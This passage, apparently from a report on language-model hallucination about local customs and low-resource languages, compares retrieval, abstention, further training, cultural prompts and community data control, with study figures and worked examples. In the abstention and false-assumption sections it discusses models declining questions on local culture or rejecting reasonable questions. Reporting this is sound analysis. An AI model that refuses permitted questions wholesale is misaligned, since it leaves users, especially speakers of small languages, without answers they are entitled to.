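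In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100 answers about local customs, 70 of them false, and a reader accepts every fluent answer and rejects every clumsy one.

| Language of the answers | False answers accepted | True answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the true and half of the false answers are clumsy | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 10 true and 50 false answers are clumsy | 20 | 20 | 50% |
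| All answers are fluent | 70 | 30 | 70% |

In both cases, better language leads the reader to accept more false answers, but also more true ones. The accepted answers become less reliable only if clumsy answers were more likely to be false. The Malayalam results are closer to the first row, while a model that makes more errors in both grammar and fact on obscure subjects would be closer to the second.

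Language mistakes can warn readers that a chatbot's answer may be wrong, but readers may not benefit from the warning. Speakers of a small language may be so used to clumsy machine text that they overlook the mistakes, or they may distrust everything a chatbot writes in their language. They may also switch to English for a more readable answer and lose whatever warning the mistakes gave them.

If a model becomes more fluent in a language without learning more about the local culture, its errors about local customs could plausibly become harder to notice, but none of these experiments tested this. A direct test would present the same true and false statements about a custom in fluent and clumsy versions, in both English and the local language. It would need both readers who practise the custom and readers who do not, because fluency can mislead only people who don't already know that a statement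 is wrong.

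## How hallucination in these domains can be reduced

Developers can give a model documents to consult, teach it to abstain, train it on local text or prompt it with more context. Only abstention can help when nobody has written down the true answer. Communities also have a say, because they hold much of the missing knowledge and may not want developers to have it.

### Retrieval

Retrieval addresses gaps in a model's parametric knowledge. It usually works as follows:

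1. A program splits a collection of documents into short passages.
2. When a question arrives, a search tool scores every passage for how well it matches.
3. The program puts the best passages into the prompt with the question.
4. The model answers, ideally from the passages instead of from its weights.

Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, adapted the search to local culture. They built their system, Simorgh, for the multiple-choice part of the competition on everyday customs described earlier. It scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and by its similarity in meaning:

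score = (0.4 × word match + 0.6 × similarity in meaning) × (1 + regional bonus)

The regional bonus is 0.3 if the passage refers to the region and 0 otherwise. Suppose both measures run from 0 to 1, and the question is about breakfast in Ireland. A general article on breakfast with a word match of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.66. A passage about Ireland with a word match of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.56 without the bonus but scores 0.73 with it, so it ranks first. The bonus can also promote a passage that mentions Ireland only in passing.

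Simorgh gives the five best passages from its search to the language model Qwen3-14B and picks the answer, A to D, to which the model assigns the highest probability. If the search finds nothing, the model answers from what it learned in training. That makes sense in a competition with four options per question, but a chatbot that did the same would be guessing.

Bayrami Asl Tekanlou and colleagues report that retrieval made results more even across languages, but they do not give the same model's score without retrieval. They compare the remaining gap only with gaps in other studies, which used other models, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Accuracy was still low for Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. Because the questions were in English, a lack of documents about the places where these languages are spoken and a lack of knowledge in the model are more likely causes than trouble reading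 the questions.

A test with open-ended questions gives clearer evidence. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CCL-XCoT*, asked two models about Singaporean culture in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Experts counted an answer as hallucination-free only if it was complete and contained no factual errors, so declining to answer also counted as a failure. Adding two retrieved paragraphs to the prompt raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's share of hallucination-free answers from 4% to 58% in Chinese and from 2% to 31% in Tamil. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker Tamil result to the model's poor grasp of Tamil text, but the search tool may also have found worse paragraphs in Tamil.

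Retrieval can miss the evidence a model needs. In FactNet's lowest tier, it raised the F1 score for evidence only from 38.1 to 47.3. Simorgh measures meaning with a small model trained mainly on English. Matching words fails if Waris Shah's name is in Gurmukhi in the question and in Shahmukhi in the passage. Even with the right passage in the prompt, models can make unsupported claims, as Thoresen and Smart found in Icelandic. Supplied knowledge still helps with checking finished text, and in *Multi-Hall-SA* it narrowed the gap between English and the South African languages by 59.4%.

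When no written source exists, a search tool may return the nearest match. A question about an undocumented village ritual could bring up a passage on a neighbouring people's ritual, and the model could present that as the answer. Requiring passages to meet a minimum relevance score would reduce this risk, but it would also discard some useful passages.

Retrieval can also make a false answer more convincing if the source is machine-written. A system that found the dubious Cree book on Amazon could report that "nikan" means "all" and cite the book. The answer would then pass an automatic check against its source. Searching only texts that speakers have reviewed would guard against this, but it leaves a much smaller collection.

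### Abstention

Teaching a model to abstain can stop it from inventing facts, though it does not supply the missing ones. Abstention methods developed in English work less well in other languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested one that asks a model to state its confidence. In low-resource languages, the Aya model gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

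They proposed a method that needs no training:

1. The model proposes an answer.
2. It writes three comments on whether the answer is correct, each in a language related to that of the question. Relatedness depends on features such as grammar, sounds, ancestry and geography.
3. It reads the comments and judges the answer true or false. If the verdict is false, it abstains.

The main measure, abstain accuracy, is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or abstains from when its answer would have been wrong. The table shows GPT-4's results on general-knowledge questions. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada.

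| How GPT-4 decided whether to abstain | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method for the low-resource group | 76.4% | 62.1% |
| Comments in the language of the question | 72.8% | 61.3% |
| Comments in English | 78.9% | 61.7% |
| Comments in randomly chosen languages | 69.8% | 63.1% |
| Comments in related languages | 78.5% | 67.8% |

Feng and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.2%, a relative increase from 62.1% to 67.8%, or 5.7 percentage points. On a test of common sense, the gain over the best older method was only 1.6 points. Both tests used questions machine-translated from English, so neither was about local culture. GPT-4 is also long out of date. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to choose which comments to use, and reports better results than strong earlier methods on two benchmarks.

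Abstain accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers a model withholds. Suppose a model would answer 30 of 100 questions about local customs correctly and 70 wrongly. If it correctly decides whether to answer 67.8% of the time in both groups, it gives about 20 correct answers and 23 wrong ones, and withholds 10 correct ones. More than half of the answers it gives are still false. If it declined every question, its abstain accuracy would rise to 70%, even though it would provide no answers.

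When a model declines to answer questions, the the people most affected are mainly those whose language or culture it has learned least about. A model that declines most questions about Igbo funerals is safer for an Igbo user than one that invents the answers, but it is also much less useful to that user than to an English speaker who pays the same price. It would help if the model abstained only on the details it lacked and told the user that customs vary between towns.

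Developers can also train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives a model some reward for answering "I don't know". On mathematics problems, a moderate reward cut wrong answers without greatly reducing performance, especially in larger models. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts points for wrong answers, would give developers more reason to train models this way.

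Such training may not carry over to local questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned through instruction tuning transfers poorly to new subjects. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a method based on instruction tuning had an abstain accuracy of 78.9% with GPT-4 in high-resource languages but 47.3% in low-resource ones. The 2026 paper also cites findings that further fine-tuning can erode abstention, so a developer who fine-tunes a finished model on local text should check afterwards whether it still abstains.

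### Further training on local text

More training can improve a model's command of a language and add facts to its weights, but adding facts is harder. In the 2024 study mentioned earlier, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions and varied how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than it learned to answer from facts it already had. As it eventually learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had learned before. Stopping the training early avoided most of these additional mistakes, but the model then learned few of the new facts.

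One explanation is that such examples train a model to answer confidently without support from its existing knowledge. A set of questions about Igbo customs could be close to the worst case, since most of the answers would be new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment used short questions and answers, so continued pretraining on ordinary local text may have different effects.

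Later work shows that a model that learns facts in one language cannot necessarily use them in another. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 10,000 English examples about Singaporean culture, mixed with general instructions. Afterwards, only 1% of Gemma 7B's answers in Tamil were free of hallucination. The comparison does not include the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the training itself increased hallucination.

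They then added two things. The first was continued pretraining that brings a sentence and its translation closer together inside the model. For each English sentence, the training minimises

loss = −ln(e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/τ))

Here s is the similarity between the sentence's hidden state and that of its true translation, the sum runs over all candidate translations in the batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose there are four candidates and τ is 0.1. If the true translation has a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.2, the loss is about 0.007. If all four have the same similarity, the loss is 1.39, and training moves the true pair closer together.

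The other addition was an answering routine in which the model reasons in English, writes a short English answer and then replies in the language of the question. The table gives the share of Gemma 7B's answers that were free of hallucinations.

| Method | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on English examples | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| The same, with retrieval | 53% | 50% | 30% |
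| Fine-tuning to reason in English first | 48% | 55% | 38% |
| Reasoning in English, plus training on translated pairs | 71% | 66% | 60% |

The gain in Tamil is large, and 60% is twice the figure for retrieval. (The paper's main claim, a 62% reduction in hallucination, is actually Gemma's gain of 62 percentage points in Chinese.) But 40% of the Tamil answers were still incomplete or wrong. The 500 test questions came from the same collection as the training examples, so the test mainly measures how well knowledge transfers from English to other languages. Such transfer offers little to a community whose customs are described badly in English or not at all.

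Local models have a mixed record. Models with extra Arabic training quoted the Qur'an far more accurately than general ones, but Mistral Saba barely improved on a general model in Bengali. *Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch for Luganda, a language of Uganda. The model scored 98.5% on grammatical agreement between words. Its perplexity was 1.20, meaning it gave the correct next token a probability of about 83% on average. That is unusually high for ordinary prose, so the test text was probably repetitive or close to the training text. Neither figure measures whether the model's statements about Uganda are true.

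Local knowledge also changes, and a developer would have to repeat the training each time. In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) consider this too expensive for a Vietnamese school tutor and warn that repeated fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned earlier. They mention a ChatGPT answer that treated Emperor Quang Trung and Nguyen Hue as two kings from opposing dynasties, although Nguyen Hue was the emperor's birth name. Their alternative keeps a file of checked lessons outside the model's weights. It reached 80.5% accuracy on a financial test, compared with 70.0% for a similar earlier method, but they did not test it on Vietnamese history.

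### Prompts that supply context

A prompt can help a model use what it has already learned. In a test by Veselovsky and colleagues, naming the country in the prompt, which any user can do for free, removed 44% of Gemma 2 9B's errors on CulturalBench. The remaining errors may involve customs the model never learned, in which case naming the country would not help.

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes cultural prompts as flexible but often inconsistent across situations. A prompt such as "answer as someone from Varanasi" may lead a model to avoid recommending beef, but it may also encourage a stereotype. According to the paper, training on cultural data has problems too, because it can reinforce the data's biases and treat a culture as unchanging.

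A prompt can also warn a model that a question might be based on a false assumption. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested two Qwen2.5 models with and without this hint on questions with false assumptions, such as when Google released ChatGPT. The table shows the share of these questions the models handled correctly.

| Language | 7 billion weights, no hint | 7 billion, hint | 72 billion weights, no hint | 72 billion, hint |
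|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The percentages imply 147 questions per language, so the hint helped the smaller model answer only two more questions correctly in Lao. The larger model did far better in Lao without the hint than the smaller one did with it. The comparison covers only questions with false assumptions, so a model that became more likely to reject any question would improve on this test, but it would also reject reasonable questions about real festivals.

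Xiao and colleagues suggest using a probe to decide when to give the warning. A probe they trained on English questions detected false assumptions with 89% accuracy in English and 79% in Khmer. This transfer between languages is much better than the near-chance transfer Datta and colleagues found, though the tasks differ. False assumptions about a well-known company may also be easier to detect than false assumptions about a Cree adjective.

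### Who controls the data

Some gaps in a model's knowledge should not be filled by collecting more text. A model trained on restricted songs or ceremonies could reveal them to anyone. Leaving them out of the training data avoids this, but the model may still invent an account of them, as described earlier. The remedy therefore requires both control of the data and a model that declines to answer questions about subjects the community has closed.

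Te Hiku Media, a charitable organisation in New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes, is the best-documented example of a community building its own language technology. It began as a radio station in 1990. Its article *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022) describes how staff digitised thousands of hours of recordings and transcribed interviews with elders, marking local phrases and explaining idioms. Transcribing by hand was slow, so in 2018 they obtained funding to develop speech recognition for Māori. The work led to Kaituhi, which transcribes Māori speech automatically.

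Transcripts of elders' speech turn oral knowledge into text and let insiders describe their own culture, which addresses two problems in the training data. They would also be a good source for retrieval, but Te Hiku's article does not measure whether its work reduces hallucination by a language model.

Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Under its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, Māori custom governs use of the data, and any benefit goes back to the people the data came from. Te Hiku does not openly release the Māori data from its Papa Reo project and considers requests for access individually. It acknowledges that open-source technology is important, but argues that large companies have the resources to profit from it and most Indigenous people do not.

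OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper prompted a dispute about the use of Indigenous data. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the release in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They asked, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), who gave developers of such models access to Indigenous data and the right to release something derived from it. OpenAI had made Whisper open so that others could build useful applications, which could include tools for Māori speakers.

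The case for openness is strong. If communities withhold accurate text, developers will train on whatever remains, which may be a missionary's account or a machine-written book. People who use ordinary chatbots, including community members who live elsewhere, will then get worse answers. About 84% of the members of Te Hiku's five tribes, for example, live outside their home region. Open data also lets outsiders find mistakes, and copies survive if an organisation closes. The developers of Pearl-Chat released their work under an open licence to keep Luganda resources accessible and editable. Te Hiku admits in its own article that communities sometimes protect knowledge so closely that it does not reach their own people.

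Much of this material can be shared without giving up control over it. Wintec's *data sovereignty* reproduces the principles of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, which state that Māori should decide which data are open and which are restricted. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), a release from New Zealand's public broadcaster, sets conditions for sharing recordings to build such tools. Only unrestricted recordings that have already been broadcast can be shared, and they cannot be used for financial gain or reused beyond what the parties agreed. The conditions also require a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use, which is a useful check on quality.

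Retrieval may suit this kind of control better than training. A community can keep its documents on its own server and correct or withdraw them, but removing a fact from a model's weights is very hard. A licence also cannot undo past copying. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) defines Māori data to include any data about Māori people or culture, and developers' existing crawls presumably contain a great deal of such data.

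Much smaller communities can also collect data themselves. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Community members translate English sentences and record speech, and elders review the results. The paired sentences are the kind of text that Zheng and colleagues needed to connect languages inside a model. But translated English sentences may contain nothing about Hula customs, so a project meant to reduce hallucination about local culture should also collect what speakers say about their own lives.

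### Remedies compared

The figures in the table come from different tests, so they do not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Facts missing from the model's weights | Hallucination-free answers in Tamil rose from 2% to 31% for LLaMA (Zheng and colleagues) | No reliable written source, or a search tool that can't find it |
| Abstention | Guessing when knowledge is missing | GPT-4 made the right decision on 67.8% of questions in seven languages, up from 62.1% (Feng and colleagues) | Many local questions go unanswered |
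| Further training | Weak language skills and missing facts | Hallucination-free answers in Tamil rose from 1% to 60% for Gemma (Zheng and colleagues) | Learning new facts can increase hallucination |
| Cultural prompts | Knowledge the model has but does not use | Accuracy on CulturalBench rose from 75% to 86% for Gemma 2 9B (Veselovsky and colleagues) | The model never learned the custom |
| Community control | Oral, restricted or badly described knowledge | Te Hiku's archive and tools, with no measured effect on hallucination | Less accurate text reaches general models |
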